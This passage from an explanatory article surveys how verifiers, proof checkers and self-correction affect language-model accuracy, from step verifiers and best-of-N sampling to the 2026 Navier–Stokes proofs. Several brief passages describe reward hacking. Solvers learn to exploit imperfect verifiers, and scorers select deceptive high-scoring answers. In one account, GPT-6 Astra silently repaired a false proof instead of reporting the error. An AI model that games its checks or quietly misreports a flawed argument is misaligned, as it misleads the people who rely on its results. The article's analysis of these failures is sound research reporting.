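The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with much smaller models and identical training solutions, using their large step verifier in place of human labellers, and the verifiers trained on step labels still did better. The gain did not require a larger solver, so it is independent of scale in the first sense. It is weak evidence of independence in the third sense, because the best verifier was built from one of the largest models of its day and the small ones were trained on its labels.

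Human labels are expensive, and researchers soon found a way to do without them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes this method, called Math-Shepherd. A model completes a partial solution several times, and the label for the latest step is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. If eight of ten completions succeed after step three but only one of ten after step four, step four is probably wrong. The verifier therefore learns to predict how likely that particular solver is to reach the answer from a given step, which is slightly different from whether the step is valid.

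*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step verifiers typically fail to generalise to mathematical problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse on these harder problems than models that write a critique.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) presents a verifier that writes out its reasoning about a solution and then answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The probability of "yes" is the score. To train one, researchers can have a stronger model write critiques with access to the correct solution, keep the critiques that reach the right verdict, and fine-tune a smaller model on them. A generative verifier can judge the same solution many times and average its verdicts, which is a second way to use inference compute, besides sampling more solutions. It also takes far more compute than a verifier that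 only reads the solution and outputs a number.

### When can checking replace a larger model?

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most directly relevant to the second sense. It compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, counting training and inference compute together. The large model answered each question once, while the small one could use the compute saved in training for extra inference.

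The same break-even formula, solved for k, gives the size of this allowance. If R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in the training text, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

m + 3(m − 1)/R.

When m is 14, the multiplier is about 258 for an R of 0.16, 63 for an R of 0.79, and 16 for an R of 22.

The small model used its compute budget either to search for solutions with a step verifier or to revise its answers in sequence and then choose among the revisions. Snell and colleagues sorted the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them, and chose the best way to use the compute at each level. This approach could match ordinary best-of-N with about a quarter of the inference compute.

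On easy and medium problems, the small model generally beat the large one at equal total compute, especially when R was low. When R was high or the problems were hard, training the larger model usually worked better. On the hardest problems, extra inference barely helped because the small model rarely produced a correct solution for the verifier to find. Checking therefore added something beyond total compute only on problems the small model could already solve some of the time.

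Several details of the set-up favoured checking. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and left that compute out of the comparison. They gave the large model more parameters but no more training text, which is not the most efficient way to use extra training compute, and they did not let it sample repeatedly. But the methods were fairly simple, and better verifiers might have extended the range of problems on which the small model outperformed the large one. The small model also needed fine-tuning for revising and verifying, because models of that time did neither well from prompting alone.

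Later work reports much larger exchange rates. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters can outperform one with 405 billion on MATH problems if it searches with a step verifier. That 400-fold difference excludes the verifier's parameters. The best strategy also varied with the solver, the step verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so developers can't expect the same exchange rate elsewhere. The result strongly supports the first sense, but it supports the second only to the extent that the verifier and the search use little compute.

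### Thousands of checks per question

Snell and colleagues had to train their verifier, but *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested how well a model could do by judging its own samples with no extra training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and then checked each answer up to 50 times. For each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and looked for errors. If the top answers had nearly equal scores, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

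| Test | One answer | Vote among 200 | Self-verification of 200 | o1-preview, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

With enough sampling and checking, an ordinary model had roughly caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. On one problem from the AIME, a hard American contest, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong number and only one was correct. The correct answer passed 98 per cent of its checks, while the most common wrong answer passed 36 per cent. A vote would not have chosen the correct answer however many samples were taken, and overall a vote among 1,000 samples did no better than a vote among 200.

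The lead over o1-preview in the table is uncertain. It amounts to one question on the AIME and two on LiveBench Reasoning, and each score comes from a single run. The table also uses published scores for o1-preview. When Zhao and colleagues ran the model themselves, it scored 77 per cent on LiveBench Reasoning, compared with 69 per cent for self-verification, but it did much worse on the AIME than OpenAI had reported.

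Checking each of 200 answers 50 times, at about 13,000 tokens per check, takes 130 million tokens, which cost about $650 per question at the time. Discarding weak answers early brought this down to $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier brought it down to $12, with somewhat lower scores. The result is good evidence for the first sense, no evidence for the second, and slight evidence against the third. When Flash both generated and verified the answers, self-verification gained less over voting than it did for Pro on all four tests, and it gained nothing on LiveBench Reasoning.

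Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used many verifiers instead of one. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 openly available models, most of which were trained to score answers or prompted to judge them. Each is unreliable, and some are much worse than others, so a plain average does poorly. Weaver gives more weight to the better ones, which it identifies from how often each pair of verifiers approves the same answer. If two verifiers err independently, that rate depends only on how accurate each one is and on the share of answers that are correct. Thirty-three verifiers make 528 pairs, which gives enough equations to estimate every verifier's accuracy. Weaver uses labels for only about 1 per cent of the questions to estimate the share of correct answers.

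Weaver averaged 87.7 per cent on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge when it chose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that does not reason at length. The model's first answers averaged 68.4 per cent, and choosing the most common answer averaged 72.2 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.7 per cent with one answer per question. Choosing a correct answer whenever the 100 included one would have scored 91.9 per cent, so Weaver achieved most of the gain a verifier could provide on these tests.

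Weaver also tested Llama 3.1 8B with verifiers no larger than itself. It averaged 70.0 per cent, against 57.2 with a vote. That is slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model's average for first answers, so the gain matched that of a roughly ninefold increase in model size, although the larger model came from a later release. This again supports the first sense. The second is much harder to argue for, because other developers had already trained the 33 verifiers, and running them all takes an amount of computation that Saad-Falcon and colleagues call potentially prohibitive.

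They reduced the compute needed for checking by training a single model of 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, this small verifier kept 98.2 per cent of Weaver's performance and added only 0.57 per cent to the compute used to generate the answers. A verifier can therefore be less than a hundredth of the solver's size. But this one was trained on the scores of much larger verifiers, using questions from the same test, so it may have learned to recognise good answers to that test more than to check answers in general.

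When Llama 3.3 70B chose among its own answers in the same comparison, it averaged 66.9 per cent, slightly below its first answers. Adding more verifiers to Weaver brought diminishing gains because the verifiers shared biases on hard questions, so their errors were also dependent.

### Solve again or verify?

Every check uses computation that could have gone into another attempt. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses at equal inference compute. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to MATH problems, and a version of the same model fine-tuned as a generative verifier checked each solution up to 32 times.

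If one counts only solutions, verification looks efficient, since it matched voting with a quarter as many. But each check took about twice as many tokens as a solution. One solution with 32 checks therefore cost as much as 65 solutions without any. Once Singhi and colleagues included this cost, verification needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage appeared only at large budgets, after voting had levelled off at around 128 samples. The pattern held for other models and tests:

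| Solver and test | Compute needed to match voting's best | Gain over voting's best | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The near-doubling on the AIME is to be expected, because the correct answer to a hard problem is more often in the minority, where voting misses it. The fine-tuned verifier matched the accuracy of an untrained one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute, so better verifiers could shift the balance between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between the two. In their main experiment, the best use of ten times as much compute was to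 generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often.

These figures don't directly test the second sense because they don't include a larger model. They show that much of the gain from a moderate inference budget comes from making repeated attempts and choosing among them by a simple count, rather than from examining the answers. A developer may still prefer voting to a single long answer for its speed. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that voting used more tokens than a longer chain of reasoning for the same accuracy but could finish 1.6 times faster, because the samples run in parallel.

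Averaging many verdicts on one answer can reinforce a consistent error, just as voting on the answer itself can. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that voting over repeated verdicts from GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, cut its accuracy on one task of checking mathematical reasoning from 76.3 to 32.0 per cent. The model was consistently applying a wrong rule, and voting made it do so more often.

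Voting can also be combined with a verifier by weighting each sample's vote by its score. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that, with 128 samples and the same generation compute, weighted voting beat best-of-N by more than ten points on average. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, so it fails whenever a wrong answer is scored highest. The comparison matches only generation compute and ignores training compute, so Snell and colleagues' experiment remains the closest test of the second sense.

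Even when a verifier clearly improves the score, little of the gain may come from checking. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and found that no verifier beat a vote among the samples where the vote was already close to the best score that choosing among them could give. On one test, the verifier did better by answering the questions itself than by choosing among the solver's answers. When the verifier is a different and stronger model, part of the gain may come from its own ability to solve the problem. An experimenter can find out only by asking it the question without showing it the candidate answers.

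## How does the gain depend on the verifier's reliability?

Repeated sampling works best with an exact verifier. A system can then use rejection sampling, drawing answers one after another until the verifier accepts one, and any answer it returns is correct. How often it succeeds depends on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the solver gets a problem right with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is

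1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, a solver that is right 2 per cent of the time succeeds 87 per cent of the time if it gets 100 tries. If p is the chance that a try is right, the solver needs 1/p tries on average, which here is 50. If p is only 0.02 per cent it needs 5,000, and if p is zero no verifier can help. The verifier may reject some correct answers, but that only adds computation. If it rejects half of them, the solver needs twice as many tries on average.

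Coverage also depends on how evenly the solver's chance of success is spread across the problems. A solver with a 2 per cent chance on every problem reaches 87 per cent coverage in 100 tries. One that always solves 2 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but its coverage stays at 2 per cent however many tries it gets.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 tries per problem. The models are old by now, but the gains were striking. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one try to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43 per cent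 with one. Coverage often followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. In many cases each tenfold increase in tries added a similar number of percentage points, over several orders of magnitude.

Brown and colleagues' comparison of model sizes bears on the second sense of independence, which counts total computation. At equal inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three of four tests, and it had also taken less compute to train. On the fourth test, competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better. Of the three tests where the smaller model did better, only one, a set of formal mathematics problems, has an exact verifier. On the other two, coverage measures what the model could have achieved with a way to pick out its correct answers.

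Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer from a model's samples on MATH, a set of competition problems, and none was reliable. They used a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. The share answered correctly with the best of the three methods rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears in one sample out of a thousand, and the reward model was not accurate enough to identify such rare answers either.

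Some of those rare correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer was graded. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27 per cent of the MATH problems with one try, got at least one correct answer to 57 per cent of them with 10,000 tries, and it seems unlikely to have reasoned its way to all of those answers. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct solutions to grade-school problems, the reasoning was sound in over 90 per cent of them, so a better verifier would have had soundly reasoned solutions to find. The combination of 33 weak verifiers described in the previous section later closed most of a similar gap, though with only 100 samples per question.

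### How a proof checker works inside a search

Mathematics has an exact verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. A small core program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved, a check that requires no mathematical judgement.

Lean can also check a proof while someone is still writing it. The prover starts with a goal, the statement to be proved, and proposes a step, such as induction on n. If the step does not apply, Lean rejects it. If it does, Lean replaces the goal with what remains to be shown. For induction, that means the first case and the passage from n to n + 1. The proof is finished when no goals remain. Proving a theorem this way is something like playing a board game, with positions, legal moves and a definite win.

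AlphaProof exploits the resemblance by combining a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method DeepMind developed for board games (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to Nature Asia (2025), the system translated 80 million statements into formal language and then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account.

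A checker of this kind stops errors from compounding. The solver can propose invalid steps, but the checker keeps them out of the proof, so the error rate per step is effectively zero and a proof of 10,000 steps is as trustworthy as one of ten. The solver still has to find the steps that lead to a complete proof. At most points many steps are valid, and Lean doesn't show which ones bring the proof closer to completion. AlphaProof has to learn that from experience.

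### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The largest recent successes in mathematics combined exact checking with very strong solvers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

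OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company found the proof using an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. It ran about 10,000 copies of the internal model at once as agents that could run code and exchange messages. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can blow up. The successful group produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

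By this account, Lean certified a finished proof rather than steering the search step by step as it had in AlphaProof. The agents may well have caught many of one another's mistakes, since they sent 2.7 million messages, but OpenAI doesn't report how much that helped.

Certification was still very useful because the written proof runs to more than 120 pages, and a mistake in a single lemma could invalidate it. Human referees might need months to rule out such a mistake. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

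Checking does not explain how the proof was found, however, since AlphaProof had an equally exact checker two years earlier. The solver and the amount of computation behind it had changed since then. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. A weaker model's p in the coverage formula may have been so close to zero on this problem that no affordable number of tries would have produced a proof Lean would accept.

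OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The source of the original inspiration is disputed. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had spent months on his own proof, questions how OpenAI reached its result so fast. OpenAI denies having seen his work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

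Buckmaster worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and their first results also combined human ideas, AI and Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that they had extended a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, localised, rapidly varying corrections. The existing flow amplifies each correction until it dominates, and then the next one is added. The extended strategy produced blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force.

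By November they had removed the force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The third result was a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. Alpöge had produced this enormous proof with an internal AI model, and it existed only in Lean.

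The third proof best illustrates what an exact verifier adds. It was long and machine-written, and nobody had yet extracted its strategy, so without Lean mathematicians would have had little reason to believe it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier had also come with a Lean proof. As models write arguments too long for people to read comfortably, the checker's main contribution may be making the results usable at all.

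### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Small conventions can make the two differ. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 - 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A careless translation of a statement about differences can therefore be provable and still differ from the original, so someone who understands both versions has to compare them.

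A solver searching hard for something a verifier will accept can end up exploiting a loosely specified problem, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. This happened with Navier–Stokes. Option C of the official problem allows an outside force. Joseph Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had in mind a fluid with no such force, and that OpenAI's proof depends on a highly contrived one. Three mathematicians soon showed that the proof's method could never work without a force. The proof answered the official question, but the version most experts cared about stayed open until Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof in November.

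The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found differences between them. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem, and they do not say that the paper's proof is wrong, but they argue that the Lean check does not verify the paper's intermediate steps.

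A simpler example in the same paper shows how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1, and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. If the only test of a translation is whether Lean accepts it, the test rewards repairing a broken argument instead of reporting it. This does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it may mislead someone who wants to rely on the written argument.

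### A ceiling that more tries cannot raise

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the solver is right with probability p. The verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a solver is right 30 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 66 per cent. If the solver is right only 5 per cent of the time, the same verifier's precision falls to 19 per cent.

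The number of tries does not appear in the formula. The chance that an answer is right is the same on every try, and so is the chance that an accepted answer is right. More tries make the system more likely to return an answer, but they do not make that answer more reliable. The gain also reaches its ceiling early. In the first example, the verifier accepts 41 per cent of answers, so the system stops after two or three tries on average.

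In terms of odds, the same formula says that the odds of an accepted answer being right are the solver's own odds multiplied by t/f, which is 4.5 here. Accepting fewer wrong answers therefore helps much more than rejecting fewer correct ones. If the verifier accepted every correct answer instead of 90 per cent, the 30 per cent solver's ceiling would rise only from 66 to 68 per cent. If it accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20, the ceiling would rise to 79 per cent. The 5 per cent solver could reach 90 per cent only if the verifier accepted no more than about one wrong answer in 190.

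A second verifier that is as good as the first but makes independent mistakes would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and raise the 30 per cent solver to 90 per cent. Running the same verifier twice helps less, and the second run adds nothing if it repeats the first run's mistakes exactly.

The verifier gain, the precision minus the solver's accuracy, is 36 percentage points for the 30 per cent solver and 14 points for the 5 per cent one. It would be about 4 points for a solver that was right 95 per cent of the time, although that gain would remove three-quarters of the remaining errors. A modest verifier therefore adds the most percentage points to a solver of middling ability.

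These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the solver is right 60 per cent of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 30 per cent, but precision is 87 per cent on the first half and zero on the second, so unlimited resampling gives 44 per cent rather than 66. On the problems the solver never gets right, the system keeps resampling until the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

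A limit on the number of tries would let the system give up on some of them. For this mixture of problems, the results are as follows:

| Tries allowed | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 14.0% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 37.3% | 23.5% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 43.2% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
| Unlimited | 43.5% | 56.5% | 0% |

After the third try, nearly every answer the system adds is wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, two tries are best, and unlimited tries are worse than not using the system. There is no reason to limit the number of tries if wrong answers do no harm.

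### Unit tests as an imperfect verifier

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in programming. Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A program can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

HumanEval and MBPP are two collections of short programming tasks with unit tests, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to each. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to decide whether an accepted program was correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models included GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's best, as well as several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models, and some older and weaker models.

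Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling with those tests would let them match that accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. They may be right, but the precision formula predicts much the same pattern without that assumption. A weaker model writes more wrong programs for each right one, so a larger share of its accepted programs would be wrong even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass. To show that weaker models' mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, one would have to compare how often wrong programs from weaker and stronger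 models pass.

In a sample of only ten false positives, the common faults were ordinary programming mistakes. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them to integers. The original tests missed this because they contained only integers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. The false positives were also less likely than correct programs to follow instructions about naming and layout.

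The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and worked out the best number of tries for models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The best number was often below ten, even though the calculation did not count computation against extra tries. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models, and with a high enough penalty it was best not to try at all. The best number was low because, as in the table above, most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model, so programs that passed only after many attempts were mostly wrong.

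The low optimal number of tries depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With no penalty for false positives, the optimum disappears. In practice, a hidden bug can do far more harm in a banking system than in a throwaway script. The optimum also depends on the model. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false positives rose slowly with more tries, so the best number of tries was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference between models.

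The ceiling is also specific to this verifier. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, and better tests would raise the ceiling. The experiment's conditions were favorable in one respect, because people had written the tests in advance and they rejected no correct programs. Developers often have no such tests and must rely on model-written ones, which may accept more incorrect programs and reject correct ones. The tasks were short, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not cover other kinds of work.

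The ceiling applies when the system returns the first accepted answer. It could instead collect many accepted answers and take a vote, running the programs on the same inputs to see which agree. If two-thirds of the accepted answers to a problem are right, a vote among enough of them will almost always be right. If only a fifth are right, the vote succeeds only when the wrong answers differ enough that none is as common as the right one. Voting can therefore lift a moderately good solver above the ceiling, but it won't reliably do the same for a weak one.

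The experiment also affects how to read the coverage figures for code. Brown and colleagues used the same tests both to accept a program and to score it, so any wrong program that passed counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues would have missed the false positives they found if they had done the same. Some of the 56 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems counted as solved may have only repairs that pass the project's tests without properly fixing the fault. The tests could also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. For 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests failed solutions listed as correct, often because they allowed only one of several valid outputs.

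### When selection finds the scorer's mistakes

With a learned scorer, accuracy can fall as the system samples more answers, not just level off. A system whose verifier accepts or rejects answers stops at the first one accepted. Best-of-N scores all N answers and picks the highest, so it returns a wrong answer if even one scores above every correct one.

Suppose 30 per cent of a solver's answers are right, 69.9 per cent are wrong in ways that the scorer recognises, and 0.1 per cent are wrong in a way that earns them the highest score of all. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the N samples include at least one right answer and none of the deceptive ones, which happens with probability

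0.999^N − 0.699^N.

The chance that the selected answer is correct rises from 30 per cent with one sample to 98 per cent with 16, then falls to 90 per cent with 100, 37 per cent with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. The scorer misjudges only one answer in a thousand, so it would look almost perfect on a test of randomly chosen answers. But a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that it scores too high, and choosing the highest score selects that answer.

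Stroebl and colleagues distinguish their ceiling from over-optimisation, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied in 2022. In over-optimisation, optimising for the score of a learned reward model eventually lowers true performance. The ceiling requires only a fixed rate of false positives, whereas over-optimisation occurs when the very highest scores go to wrong answers more often than slightly lower scores do.

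As a real scorer ranks more samples, the accuracy of its top choice may level off or fall, depending on which answers score highest. If the proportion of right to wrong answers at the top of the ranking stays steady, more samples change little. The reward model that Brown and colleagues tested behaved roughly like this, levelling off at around 100 samples. If high-scoring wrong answers increasingly fill the top of the ranking, accuracy falls, as it did beyond about 400 samples for the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021. A developer cannot tell from the scorer's average accuracy which will happen, so they have to measure the system with as many samples as it will use.

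Training a solver to earn high scores also favors answers that deceive the verifier, and the solver may learn to produce them rather than only finding them by chance. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

A developer can limit the damage by taking fewer samples, or by taking a vote among many high-scoring answers so that one overrated answer cannot decide the result. The developer can also find the overrated answers and train the scorer on them, as Lightman and colleagues did with their step verifier.

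## Can a model correct its own answers when asked to?

A language model can try to repair its own mistakes, whereas a system that samples many answers can only choose among them. The model writes an answer, criticises it, and then uses the criticism to write a new version. Because the same model does all three steps, nobody has to train a verifier, but one round takes three calls instead of one.

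*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of this loop. It used separate prompts for answering, giving feedback and revising, each with a few worked examples. The feedback examples named a specific fault and remedy. In one case, the model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, then criticized it as slow, suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, and used that formula in the revised program. Earlier drafts and feedback stayed in the prompt. The loop ended after four rounds, or sooner if the model found nothing left to improve.

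Having models critique and revise their own answers improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. The gains were largest where quality is partly a matter of taste. In conversation, for example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its first ones 74.6 per cent of the time. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, however, the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT reported that everything looked good in 94 per cent of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so it could fix some of its mistakes but rarely noticed them itself.

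### How the answer key inflated early results

Other early papers did report large gains in reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of the best-known ones had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with the answer key and had the model revise only if the answer was wrong. The model therefore had more chances to fix its wrong answers and no chance to spoil a right one.

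Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with the key and then without it, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
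| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the key, every gain turned into a loss. Even the gains with the key may have had little to do with reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed at random among the remaining options each time the key rejected an answer would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and half by the end of the second. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, which is nearly all of the improvement in the table.

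Reviewing its answers sometimes helped GPT-3.5. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, so it counted the absences twice. On review, it corrected the total from $18 to $24. But when it changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

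The wording of the request also mattered. Some prompts asked the model to find the problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When asked more neutrally to verify its answer, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent on GSM8K after one round, a difference of one question in the 200 tested. That is better evidence that review failed to help than that it did harm. Llama 2, given the same neutral request, fell from 62.0 to 41.5 per cent after two rounds.

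Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that it had to use all of them. The feedback step made up for this, and coverage of the concepts rose from 44 to 67 per cent. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts at the first attempt, and the revision loop lowered that to 75.1 per cent.

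The other comparison did not control for the number of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies debating for two rounds, which takes nine responses, scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2 per cent. Debate's improvement over a single answer probably came from having several attempts to compare.

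### Repairs minus losses

The net effect of a review is the share of answers it repairs minus the share it spoils. Let p be the solver's accuracy. If the review flags a fraction a of wrong answers and repairs a fraction r of those, and flags a fraction b of right answers and spoils a fraction s of those, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)ar − pbs.

To take some purely illustrative rates, suppose the review flags 55 per cent of wrong answers and repairs 40 per cent of the ones it flags. It also flags 10 per cent of right answers and spoils half of those. It then repairs 22 per cent of all wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of all right ones, which sounds like a good bargain. The result depends on how many of each there are:

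| Solver's accuracy | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.0 | 2.5 | +8.5 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.5 | −2.3 |
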